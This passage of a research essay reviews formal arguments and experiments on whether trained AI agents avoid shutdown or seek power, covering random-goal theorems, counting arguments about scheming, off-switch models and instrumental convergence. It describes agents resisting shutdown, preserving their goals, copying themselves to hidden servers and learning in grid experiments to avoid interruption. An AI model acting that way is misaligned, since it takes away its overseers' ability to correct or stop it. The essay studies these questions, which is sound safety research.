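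Brown and Young partly avoided this last problem by observing what agents did instead of asking them. The agents developed orderly preferences without being trained for consistency, but those preferences depended partly on the order of the training. This dependence fits Turner's view that a network's history shapes what it pursues, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that its goal is drawn at random from all the goals compatible with its training.

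## Is a random draw a fair model of how goals generalize?

Suppose a trained agent does have a goal that a reward function can describe. To predict what the agent will do in a new situation, Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training was equally likely to produce any goal that fits its behaviour so far. They offer no argument for this assumption, and both Turner and Thorstad have criticized it.

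### The unattended snake

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad asks us to imagine finding an unattended pet albino snake. Most of us would walk away, although we have never been in this situation before. We could also steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children, but the number of such options hardly affects the chance that we will walk away. We have learned from other experiences that stealing is wrong, and we apply this to albino snakes too.

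An agent whose goal is a random draw would behave differently. For every goal that makes walking away the best choice, there is an equally likely goal that swaps the rewards for walking away and stealing the albino snake. The probability of walking away is therefore at most one half, and each further option lowers this limit. Having learned in training never to steal goats or garden snakes makes no difference, because the agent has never been in a state with an albino snake. Taken literally, the assumption makes training useless for almost everything an agent does in situations it didn't encounter in training.

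Thorstad argues that this conflicts with what researchers have found about leading AI systems. These systems learn to represent features of situations, such as snakes and theft, and use them to respond sensibly, though imperfectly, to new cases. He thinks an agent that has met similar situations may likewise infer that it should honour a request to shut down, especially if the request is urgent and comes with good reasons.

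Thorstad mostly has language models in mind, which the theorem was not meant to cover. But small agents also carry features over to new cases, as Turner argued using the example of the maze-solving mouse. Even the CoinRun agent applies the same wrong goal in level after level.

The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally in the new state, so its skills must carry over perfectly, while nothing it learned about what to value carries over. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, made a related complaint, which he called the wise fool problem. Arguments for power-seeking often describe agents that are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons against doing so. The CoinRun agent shows that skills can carry over better than the intended goal does, but the gap is much smaller than the random draw assumes.

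### Dreamland

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that the counts also depend on how we divide shutdown into states. He replaces the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' junction environment with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave it. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

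If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either room. The theorem of Turner and colleagues then implies that, in every orbit, at least as many goals favour Dreamland over a room as favour the room over Dreamland. The effect can be large. Suppose, in an example that is not Thorstad's, that there are three rooms and 97 dream states, and that the agent can stay in any of them and receive its reward at every step. A very patient agent will settle wherever the reward is highest, which is in Dreamland for 97% of the shuffled goals. With one off state instead of the 97 dream states, only 25% of the goals favoured shutdown.

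Thorstad thinks this creates a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers could make agents safe just by teaching them about it. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike, and so value Dreamland about as much as a single shutdown state. Thorstad sympathizes with this answer. But if the number of states doesn't matter in Dreamland, we need a reason to think it matters in the rooms.

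Krakovna and Kramar's theorem has a similar weakness, since it assumes exactly one off state. Suppose there were m off states, each available from the new state. We could still exchange the reward of the best one with that of each of the n recurrent states, but up to m different goals could now turn into the same swapped goal. The guarantee would fall from n/(n + 1) to n/(n + m). With three rooms and ten ways of being off, it would be only 23%, instead of 75%. (This extension isn't in their paper either.)

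A defender could reply that we should count only outcomes that learned goals are likely to distinguish. A robot that wants clean kitchens cares which kitchens it cleans and how well, but finds all the dream states equally useless. Running then offers many different outcomes and Dreamland offers one, however many states we draw in the diagram. This seems to me the natural way out of the dilemma, but it requires some knowledge of what agents learn to care about, and the random draw was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

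### Values an agent could easily have had

Thorstad's other objection in that paper is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. In his example, an agent in the junction environment values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 0, 1 or 2, so it shuts down, even though some shuffled versions of these values favour a room. The shuffled values matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them, for example after slightly different training.

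Thorstad doubts that a random draw is a fair model. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. With a different upbringing he might have had different values, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had these two swapped. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 doesn't change this. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. That is three quarters, as in the earlier example with shutdown and three rooms, but nobody would conclude that Thorstad had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal.

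The example is convincing because people learn a great deal about robbery from an ordinary upbringing. An agent may or may not learn as much about shutdown from its training. Thorstad also directs this objection at the model of Turner and colleagues, which leaves out learning. In a 2024 paper, he calls such theorems "designer-neutral" because they show what could happen if nobody used judgment in designing an agent, whereas we want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make.

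Krakovna and Kramar partly meet this objection by counting only goals that fit the training. In an online exchange with Jannes Elstner, another forum member argued that a random draw, though still unrealistic, is a more reasonable model of how an agent generalizes to unseen situations than of how it gets its whole reward function. Elstner agreed that the restriction was an improvement. A draw from all reward functions includes those that training rules out. Drawing only the rewards of unseen states excludes them, but still ignores any indirect evidence training provides about those states. How much indirect evidence there is has been debated much more widely.

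### The count that predicts failure

*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, discusses whether training might produce "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. One argument he considers is that a system needs fairly specific goals to behave well for honest reasons, whereas almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming. On this argument, "more" of the possible systems that do well in training are schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect to get one. Carlsmith prefers a vaguer version, that we should take the possibility seriously because there are many ways to become a schemer.

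Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that the same reasoning implies that neural networks should never generalize. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but one that has only memorized its training examples can do almost anything there. More functions memorize than generalize, so by this reasoning we should expect networks to memorize.

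Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, and the network trained on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answer to all 992. A function chosen at random from these would get a new problem right about once in 19,999 attempts, but networks trained on this task do generalize to new problems. By the same reasoning, larger networks should generalize worse, since they can represent more functions, but they usually generalize better.

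Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so an inability to represent them can't be why ordinary training avoids them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. The resulting networks had nearly perfect training scores but did little better than chance on a test where ordinary training reached 98.5%. Many of them also had weights similar to the ordinary network's, which shows that ordinary training avoided bad solutions that were close by.

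The random-draw assumption has the same form as the argument Belrose and Pope parody. An agent's training doesn't logically limit the rewards of states it could not have reached, just as the 992 addition problems don't logically limit the answers to the other problems. For addition, we know that treating all the remaining possibilities as equally likely gives a very bad prediction.

One could resist the comparison by treating goals differently from behaviour. If an agent had a general planning system and a separate "goal slot", training might determine the planning system well but the contents of the slot badly. The goal could then resemble a random draw even though networks generalize well at addition. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce this design, because a planning system that could serve any goal would have to retain information that is useless for the current one,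 and specializing is usually more efficient. They also deny that goals are anything more than patterns in behaviour. On that view, there is little reason to expect goals to generalize at random when behaviour does not.

### What should we count?

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which tells us to give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. But the result depends on how we list the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, an essay from May 2026, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then a random chord, which is a straight line between two points on the circle. The puzzle is how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

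- If we pick the two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely. The question has no answer until we know how somebody will choose the chord, and "a random goal" likewise has no definite meaning until we know something about how training produces goals. Shuffling rewards among states is one way to pick a random goal, and Dreamland shows that the answer can change when we describe the same shutdown with more states.

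The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that they had counted the wrong things. He agrees that counting functions is unsound, but thinks we can count the ways of implementing them. Suppose a program has room for 100 bits, each a one or a zero, and a simple rule needs only 20 of them. The other 80 can take any value, so 2^80 programs follow the rule. A rule that needs 50 bits leaves only 50 free, so 2^50 programs follow it. A program chosen at random is then about a billion times more likely to follow the simple rule. Counting programs therefore predicts that a learner will find the general pattern in its data rather than memorize the data.

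The researcher Steven Byrnes made a similar point in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay. He regards counting and simplicity as two ways of describing the same thing, because a simpler specification leaves more bits that can take any value. He therefore thinks the essay is wrong to say that counting predicts memorization.

These replies defend counting arguments in general, but they don't support the one in the DeepMind proof, whose random draw gives every training-compatible goal in an orbit the same probability, however simple or complicated its pattern. Hubinger believes there are valid counting arguments for instrumental convergence, but says they have to count algorithms, not functions. He also concedes that we don't yet understand neural network weights well enough to do such a count over them. We would therefore have to find out empirically whether more networks avoid shutdown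 than accept it, since swapping rewards in a proof can't establish this.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* takes the middle position that counts provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train systems. For instance, most possible DNA sequences for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse might produce one without legs, yet evolution has repeatedly produced legs. A selection process can make a feature common even if few possible designs have it, so we need to know what the process selects for.

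### What gradient descent favours

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to their weights to improve performance. When many functions fit the training data equally well, training is still more likely to produce some than others, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith cites experiments on which functions neural networks are likely to compute before they have seen any data. In one, a small network turned a string of ones and zeros into a single one or zero. The network was more likely to compute simpler functions, meaning those whose list of outputs a standard method could compress further.

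Belrose and Pope add that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. They count this as evidence against scheming because a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it was no longer in training. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That figure is hard to justify from the failure of the counting argument, because a bad argument for scheming is not evidence against scheming, so it has to rest on their brief remarks about inductive bias.

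The CoinRun results are evidence of the same bias in reinforcement learning. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay observed that astronomically many strange goals would also have fitted those levels without making the agent look for coins elsewhere. The agents instead learned something close to the intended goal, presumably because it was simpler than the alternatives.

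A bias towards simple goals can make an agent more or less likely to resist shutdown than a random draw would, depending on which simple rules fit its training. "Go right" is simple, though it isn't the intended goal, and it gives an agent that has never met an off switch no reward for being off. Swapping the off state's reward with that of a state further to the right would produce a goal that favours shutdown, but it would also add an arbitrary exception to the rule. The bias therefore makes that goal less likely than a random draw would. "Do what the operators ask" is also a simple rule. An agent that learned it from thousands of different requests would probably shut down on request too, and a goal that favoured resisting would then need an exception.

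### How uneven can the draw be?

Critics have shown that the draw is not uniform, but the theorem might still hold if the draw is only moderately uneven. The following extension, which is not from the literature, shows how uneven the draw can be before the theorem fails.

Suppose that no goal favouring shutdown is more than c times as likely to be learned as any of its n swapped versions. Let S be the probability that the agent learns a goal that favours shutdown, and A the probability that it learns one that favours avoiding it. Each goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions, each at least 1/c times as likely as the original. No two of these versions coincide, as the original proof requires, so we can add up their probabilities:

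A ≥ (n/c) · S.

Leaving ties aside, S is 1 − A. Substituting this and solving for A gives

A ≥ n/(n + c).

When c is 1, this is the original guarantee of n/(n + 1). Other values give the following results:

| Number of swaps (n) | Largest ratio (c) | Minimum probability of avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 30 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

A bias of 30 to 1 towards shutdown almost destroys the guarantee when there are three rooms, but hardly matters when there are 1,000 recurrent states. The draw therefore doesn't have to be exactly uniform in a rich environment, provided that the bias stays the same as the number of states grows. Even where the guarantee is weak, it doesn't follow that the agent will probably shut down.

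Thorstad's objection amounts to saying that c may grow with n. In the snake example, people are just as likely to walk away when there are more ways to mistreat the snake. The small remaining probability is divided among more options, so each becomes less likely compared with walking away. If, however many alternatives there were, an agent had a 90% chance of learning a goal that favours shutdown, c would have to be at least 9n, which is 27 for three rooms and 9,000 for a thousand.

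We can also allow for a few exceptional goals. Suppose that these have a total probability of ε and that the limit c applies to all other goals that favour shutdown. The same steps then give

A ≥ (1 − ε) · n/(n + c).

If the exceptions are rare, the guarantee barely changes. But suppose training has a 60% chance of teaching the agent a general rule that it should shut down when asked. With n = 1,000 and c = 30, the guarantee is then only 39%, and adding rooms can't raise it above 40%. The dispute therefore depends on whether training gives agents a general rule that covers shutdown. A large number of alternatives can outweigh a considerable bias if there is no such rule, but the number is largely irrelevant if there is one.

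### What does training teach about shutdown?

The strongest argument for the theorem is that training may teach agents very little about shutdown. The snake example relies on years of learning about property and theft, but a game-playing agent that has never had the option of switching itself off has no comparable experience. Training may have taught it general features that apply to new levels, but it is hard to see why any of them would make being off especially attractive. We can defend the theorem in such a case without believing that goals generalize at random, as long as nothing in training favours shutdown by a factor comparable to the number of alternatives.

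Thorstad grants that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and that adding more could make systems safer. But he says this is an informal argument to which the theorem contributes nothing, since the theorem only works out the consequences of an implausible assumption. He is right that the proof gives no evidence about what training contains. With the weaker assumption about c, however, the proof does show what would follow if training contained little about shutdown, and his objection to the uniform draw no longer defeats that conditional result.

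The theorem is harder to apply to language models. Their training data includes a great deal of text about switching off machines, and they are trained on many different instructions, so a general rule for handling requests is much more plausible for them than for a game-playing agent. That rule might be to comply or to finish the task they were given, and neither resembles a random draw.

To distinguish these views, researchers could train many agents in the same way from different starting weights, then offer each an off switch and a varying number of rooms that differ in ways the agents care about. If goals generalize like random draws, about a quarter of very patient agents should shut down when there are three rooms and about 3% when there are thirty, assuming the off state's reward recurs as the rooms' rewards do. If Thorstad is right, the share that shuts down should depend much more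 on what the agents learned in training than on the number of rooms.

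## Do other formal arguments agree, and do they reach power over people?

The random draw is the hardest part of the DeepMind proof to defend, so an argument that reached a similar conclusion without it would help. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) starts with an agent that already has preferences and asks when it would leave its off switch alone. He does not count goals or consider how training produces them.

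### Preferences about the button

Thornley calls an agent shutdownable if it shuts down when we want it to. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is shutdownable because it doesn't know that anyone could switch it off and couldn't stop them anyway. Thornley is concerned with agents that know about the switch and can resist being switched off, for instance by disabling the switch, making threats or copying themselves to another server.

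In his model, the agent believes that someone will press a shutdown button with probability g if it leaves the button alone. It can also try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h. The three actions differ only in these probabilities. Thornley assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else it could choose.
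- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges each action by what it expects to happen and to do next.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, provided that everything else is the same.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind when probability shifts from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
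- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

He proves that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the prospect of staying on, and will reliably try to cause the press if it prefers the prospect of being off. If g is 50% and f is 10%, for example, prevention moves 40 percentage points of probability from the prospect the agent likes less to the one it likes more, and by the last condition the agent must prefer that.

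The agent will therefore leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two prospects. Thornley's second theorem suggests that this is rare in a useful agent. It also assumes completeness, which means that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. His example is an agent that can discover between zero and five facts in either a short life or a long one. For a given length of life, it prefers more facts to fewer. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one. Because it prefers three facts to two when both lives are long, it must then prefer three facts in a long life to three in a short one. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long life. In the other 30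 or more, it has a reason to interfere with the button.

Interfering with the button usually takes time or other resources, but a third theorem implies that even a slightly patient agent will sometimes accept doing worse now in order to manipulate the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. Patience also made shutdown less attractive in the DeepMind proof, although only because no reward was negative.

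Thornley's result is stronger than Krakovna and Kramar's in one respect, since his agents interfere with people's control of the switch rather than just choosing something other than shutting down. It is weaker in another, since an agent that meets all six conditions may want to be switched off, and the theorems don't make this less likely than wanting to stay on. To predict resistance, Thornley relies on the informal argument that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running. Turner's doubts also apply here, because a network with several drives that depend on the situation may not have the stable preferences that the theorems require.

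Thornley mainly wants to guide designers, who can be sure that an agent won't manipulate the button only if the agent violates at least one of the conditions. Most of the conditions are hard to give up. For example, an agent that never thinks one step ahead would be of little use. He is exploring agents that violate completeness and so have no preference between an earlier and a later shutdown.

### What a request changes

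In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to do anything. He adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, who picked up something disgusting on a walk but dropped it when told to. The dog would rather eat such things, but once someone asks him to drop them, he prefers to drop them.

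The shutdown request could change the agent's choice by changing its beliefs. Someone who urgently asks it to stop probably has a reason, so the agent should think it more likely that carrying on will end badly. The request could also mean that manipulating the button now goes against a person's wishes. An agent that cares about those wishes may not otherwise mind manipulating the button, but it will mind after being asked to shut down, which violates Thornley's condition that the agent doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button.

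Thornley doubts that we could rely on training agents to dislike manipulating the button, because the concept is complicated and we understand AI systems too poorly to be confident that the dislike would be general and strong enough. Thorstad answers that we would need to train this aversion only if agents were otherwise willing to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. That is a much stronger assumption than assuming that agents won't always do what we want. He gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but isn't a threat to his life.

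His point about beliefs draws on the Off-Switch Game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which AI agents defer to people because they are uncertain what people prefer. Suppose an agent wants whatever its owner wants. It has a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent lets the owner decide, and the owner always decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only when it is good. Deferring is then worth 6 on average, so the agent defers.

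*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two reasons why an agent might not do this. It might not value learning, and even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people prefer. In the example, the second problem can be represented by e, the probability the agent assigns to the owner deciding wrongly. Deferring is then worth 6 − 10e, so when e is above 40%, the agent expects to do better by going ahead without asking.

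An agent may also know things that people don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that in this case even an agent helping a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown. For example, a robot might know that an alarming noise is harmless and keep working because its owner would want it to if the owner knew. This is fine if the robot is right, but an off switch is supposed to protect us when the robot is wrong, and it can't if it works only when the robot agrees.

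These models of deference also assume that the agent wants to help. An agent with a misgeneralized goal may not. If an agent only wants to go right, finding out that its designers wanted the coin gives it no reason to turn round. A request could even make such an agent more likely to resist, since it is a sign that someone is about to press the button. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, the benefit of prevention is

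(g − f) · (U_on − U_off),

where U_on and U_off are the values it gives to staying on and being off. If f is zero and a request raises g from 1% to 90%, prevention becomes 90 times as valuable.

Thorstad's reply therefore works for agents that have learned to care at least somewhat about what people want. Language models may well be such agents, because they have had a lot of training in following requests. We have much less reason to expect this of an agent that has only played a game, although such an agent is also less likely to know it has an off switch.

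### Random desires without a bias towards survival

Nick Bostrom lists five means that serve most goals: self-preservation, keeping one's goals, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests this list by assuming for the sake of argument that an advanced agent's desires are random, then working out what the agent would probably do. He represents desires as a function that assigns a number to each way the world could go. The numbers are random, with the same expected value for every world. Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it, and the numbers for different worlds are independent.

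Gallow proves that, for any two plans with different expected consequences, the agent is then just as likely to prefer either one. This is consistent with the theorems of Turner and colleagues. In the earlier example with shutdown and three rooms, if being off counts towards reward at every step, half of the 24 goals favour shutdown over room A and half favour room A. But 18 of the goals make some room the best choice, because three of the four places to end up require the agent to keep running. Comparing plans two at a time misses what the best plans have in common, so Gallow also examines choices among more than two options and choices made in sequence, and finds three biases.

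The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. If desires follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, our uncertainty about the expected utility of an action A has the standard deviation

σ · √(Σ_W P_A(W)²),

where P_A(W) is the probability that A leads to world W. The square root is 1 if A leads to a single world for certain, and 1/2 if it could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. An action with a certain result is therefore more likely to be very good or very bad, while an average over several worlds tends to be middling. If the agent has one action with a certain result and two actions that each lead to four equally likely worlds, all of them different, the chances that each action is best work out at about 40%, 30% and 30%.

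The agent is also more likely to choose actions that allow more choices later. In one of Gallow's examples, it can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. With ten prizes whose values come from the same distribution, today's has a one in ten chance of being the best, so the agent will probably wait.

Finally, the agent tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. It may also care about whether its desires change, so there are three outcomes to compare: a with the old desires, b with the old desires, and a with the new ones. If their values come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its desires two times out of three. Gallow notes that an agent with this bias may not let us shut it down to change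 what it wants. Changing what it wants is one of the main reasons people would want to shut down an agent with a misgeneralized goal.

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rational agents have to preserve their goals, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to do what its goal requires. This is an objection to deriving goal preservation from rationality alone, but it doesn't follow that agents will let people change their goals. In Gallow's example, the agent evaluates the change beforehand, using the desires it has then, and usually finds that it would make things worse.

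Gallow finds a bias towards having more choices, but no general bias towards survival or the other items on Bostrom's list. Suppose his agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Other things being equal, it will probably play, because playing opens up more possible choices, even though it might die. The bias does favour staying on when shutdown closes off every other choice, as in the DeepMind proof.

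Gallow argues that these biases only weakly support predictions of catastrophe. A world without people might offer an agent fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on it. Trying to eliminate people might also leave a lot to chance, because the result would depend on how they responded. And an action can be more likely than others but still unlikely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither.

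In a discussion with readers of a draft, Gallow defended his way of sampling desires as the most natural he could think of, and asked critics which distribution they would use instead. The independence assumption seems to me the most doubtful part. An agent that enjoys counting sheep in one world will probably enjoy it in a very similar world, and if desires are related in this way, the number of worlds an action leaves open matters less. Dreamland raised the same problem for the earlier theorems.

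### When more power is better for any goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) does not assume independence. His agents move through decision trees of choices, chance events and a finite number of final outcomes. Each agent maximizes expected utility, where the utility function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. This function is drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and doesn't rule out any range of utility functions, and it almost never gives every outcome the same value. Rewards need not arrive step by step, and there is no discount factor.

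Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of prospects, where a prospect is a set of probabilities for the outcomes. He considers four ways to define "wider" precisely. Some of them let us relabel the outcomes before comparing two positions, as the orbits of Turner and colleagues do.

| What the more powerful position offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
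|---|---|
| Every prospect the other position offers, and more | More likely than the other |
| Every prospect the other position offers, with room to shift its probabilities in any direction | Almost certain |
| A relabelled copy of every prospect the other position offers, and more | At least as likely as the other |
| A relabelled copy of every prospect the other position offers, with room to shift its probabilities in any direction | More likely than the other |

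Having more options after a choice doesn't always make that choice more likely. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcome 1 a probability of 1/2 and outcome 2 a probability of 1/3. Going down lets the agent either swap these two probabilities or shift even more probability to outcome 2. Outcome 3 has a probability of 1/6 in every case. Going down gives more options, including a relabelled copy of the prospect from going up. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and an agent with the opposite preference will go down, so the two choices are equally likely.

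Tarsney applies his results to survival. A dead agent can't influence anything, so it faces only one prospect. A living agent could get roughly the same prospect by doing nothing, and it usually has other options as well. By the first two rows of the table, the agent is therefore more likely to choose survival, and usually almost certain to. This assumes that the agent doesn't value being off in itself. In the DeepMind proof, the off state has its own reward, which a running agent can't collect. The running agent's options include relabelled copies of the off state but not the off state itself, so the third row guarantees only that the agent is at least as likely to stay on as to shut down.

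Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so the first two comparisons rarely apply to them. The other two can rank some of these choices because they allow relabelling, but none of the four can rank every pair of situations. Tarsney proves that no way of ranking all situations by power could always predict what a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one situation, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, and each of the rest has a probability of 1/12. The better situation depends on what kind of agent it is:

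| Agent's values | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome worth 0, the other nine worth 1 | 1 | 11/12 |
| One outcome worth 1, the other nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. So we can't say which situation gives more useful power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

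The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No agent of this kind can do better than that, whatever its goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. But whether an agent would take a risk to get it depends on how well the agent expects to do without trying. Suppose a failed attempt leads to the worst outcome, worth 0, and success to the best, worth 1. An agent that expects 0.6 without trying should try if its chance of success is above 60%, but one that expects 0.99 needs a chance above 99%.

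Tarsney concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is partly true but may have little predictive value. It would be more informative about a superhuman agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power has significant drawbacks. He also stresses that he has given no reason to think actual AI systems will have random goals. Krakovna and Kramar go further on this point by trying to identify which goals training leaves open.

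### From staying on to taking over

Turner and colleagues believed that their results about shutdown would extend to power over others. They conjectured that very patient optimal agents will usually gather resources at the expense of everyone around them. The idea has some intuitive appeal, because resources let an agent do more, and people could use the same resources to stop it. But their model contains no other agents, so the conjecture goes beyond what they proved.

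In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad says that an argument for catastrophe would need a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The claim is that there are things many intelligent agents would probably pursue so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. This is much stronger than the claim that many agents will seek some power. For example, hardly any of the people who want to be paid also want to rule the world.

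Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting to a different premise. Their theorems support the claim that an agent with dangerous aims would resist shutdown, but they don't show that agents are likely to have dangerous aims. As Gallow argued, keeping one's options open doesn't obviously require taking over. The mathematical definition of power also covers any improvement in an agent's ability to achieve its goals, so an agent could seek power in that sense to help humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. Slightly wrong values aren't enough to make an agent dangerous either. An agent that cared a little too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow anyone for that reason.

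In a related objection, Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and on how well an action fits a goal, and finds that neither supports a dangerous form of instrumental convergence. The question matters because, for example, seizing a power station might promote an agent's goal of going right compared with doing nothing, but would probably be a waste of time compared with just going right.

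Power for one agent doesn't always mean less power for others either. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. He expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. A dispute over an off switch is a clear case, since the agent can be sure of staying on only if people can't switch it off. How much power it would need over them depends on the circumstances. Copying itself to a server they don't know about might be enough, and would take far less power than ruling the world. If people kept looking for the copies, it would have a reason to seek more control.

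Defenders of the theorems can also reply that shutdown avoidance is dangerous even if the agent has no interest in power over people. When an agent turns out to have the wrong goal, people would normally switch it off and retrain it. An agent that resists this removes a safeguard, whatever its goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 100 has a goal that would do serious harm if nobody stopped it. If people can stop 95% of these agents in time, one agent in 2,000 does serious harm. If resistance cuts that to 50%, one in 200 does, which is ten times as many.

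Thorstad accepts that, in arguments about catastrophe, resistance to shutdown answers the objection that we could simply turn a dangerous system off. But he argues that it can't replace an argument that such systems are likely to exist. He also points out that this answer works only if an agent resists when its actions would lead to catastrophe and people have asked it to stop. An agent that would ignore a shutdown notice to finish some harmless task might still stop if it learned that many lives were at risk.

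That hope is reasonable if the agent cares about people but has misjudged how important its task is. But an agent that does serious harm because it doesn't care about people at all would also have no reason of its own to respect their request.

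## What do experiments on trained systems show?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. Such a test would present many trained agents with an off switch for the first time. Clark treats it as an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

In many other experiments, a trained system could accept, delay or resist shutdown. These experiments are most informative about the theorem if the situation was new to the system, shutdown was a real option, and a misgeneralized goal explains the behaviour better than the training reward or the instructions do. Experiments that meet all three conditions are hard to find.

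### Grids with a delay button

In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents in a small grid where the agents could be interrupted. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) recount in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that agents trained with the Rainbow algorithm allowed shutdown, as earlier theory had predicted, but agents trained with A2C, a policy gradient method, learned to resist it, since an uninterrupted agent can earn more reward. The researchers trained and tested the A2C agents in the same grid, so the training reward explains their resistance without any misgeneralized goal.

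The same is true of the ordinary agents in Thornley and colleagues' own experiment. Their main grid contains a button and three coins, worth 1, 2 and 3. An episode lasts four steps, or eight if the agent walks onto the button. The best coin within reach is worth 2 in a short episode and 3 in a long one. Agents trained to collect coins press the button almost every time.

Thornley and colleagues wanted agents that don't care how long they run. Such an agent should prefer more coins to fewer in episodes of the same length, but have no preference between a short episode and a long one. They take "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random. To produce this behaviour, they have the agent play the same grid many times in a row. In round i, a coin of value c earns a reward of

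λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where N is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the most the agent could have collected in an episode of that length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long episode four times in a row. A fifth long episode then earns 0.9², or 81%, of the usual reward, while a short one earns 0.9⁻², or about 123%. The agent can't simply alternate, because every round looks the same to it. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best it can do is to pick each length with equal probability and then collect as much as possible.

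They score agents on two measures. Neutrality is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent is equally likely to pick either and 0 if it always picks the same one. An agent that pressed the button 97% of the time would score about 0.19. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose.

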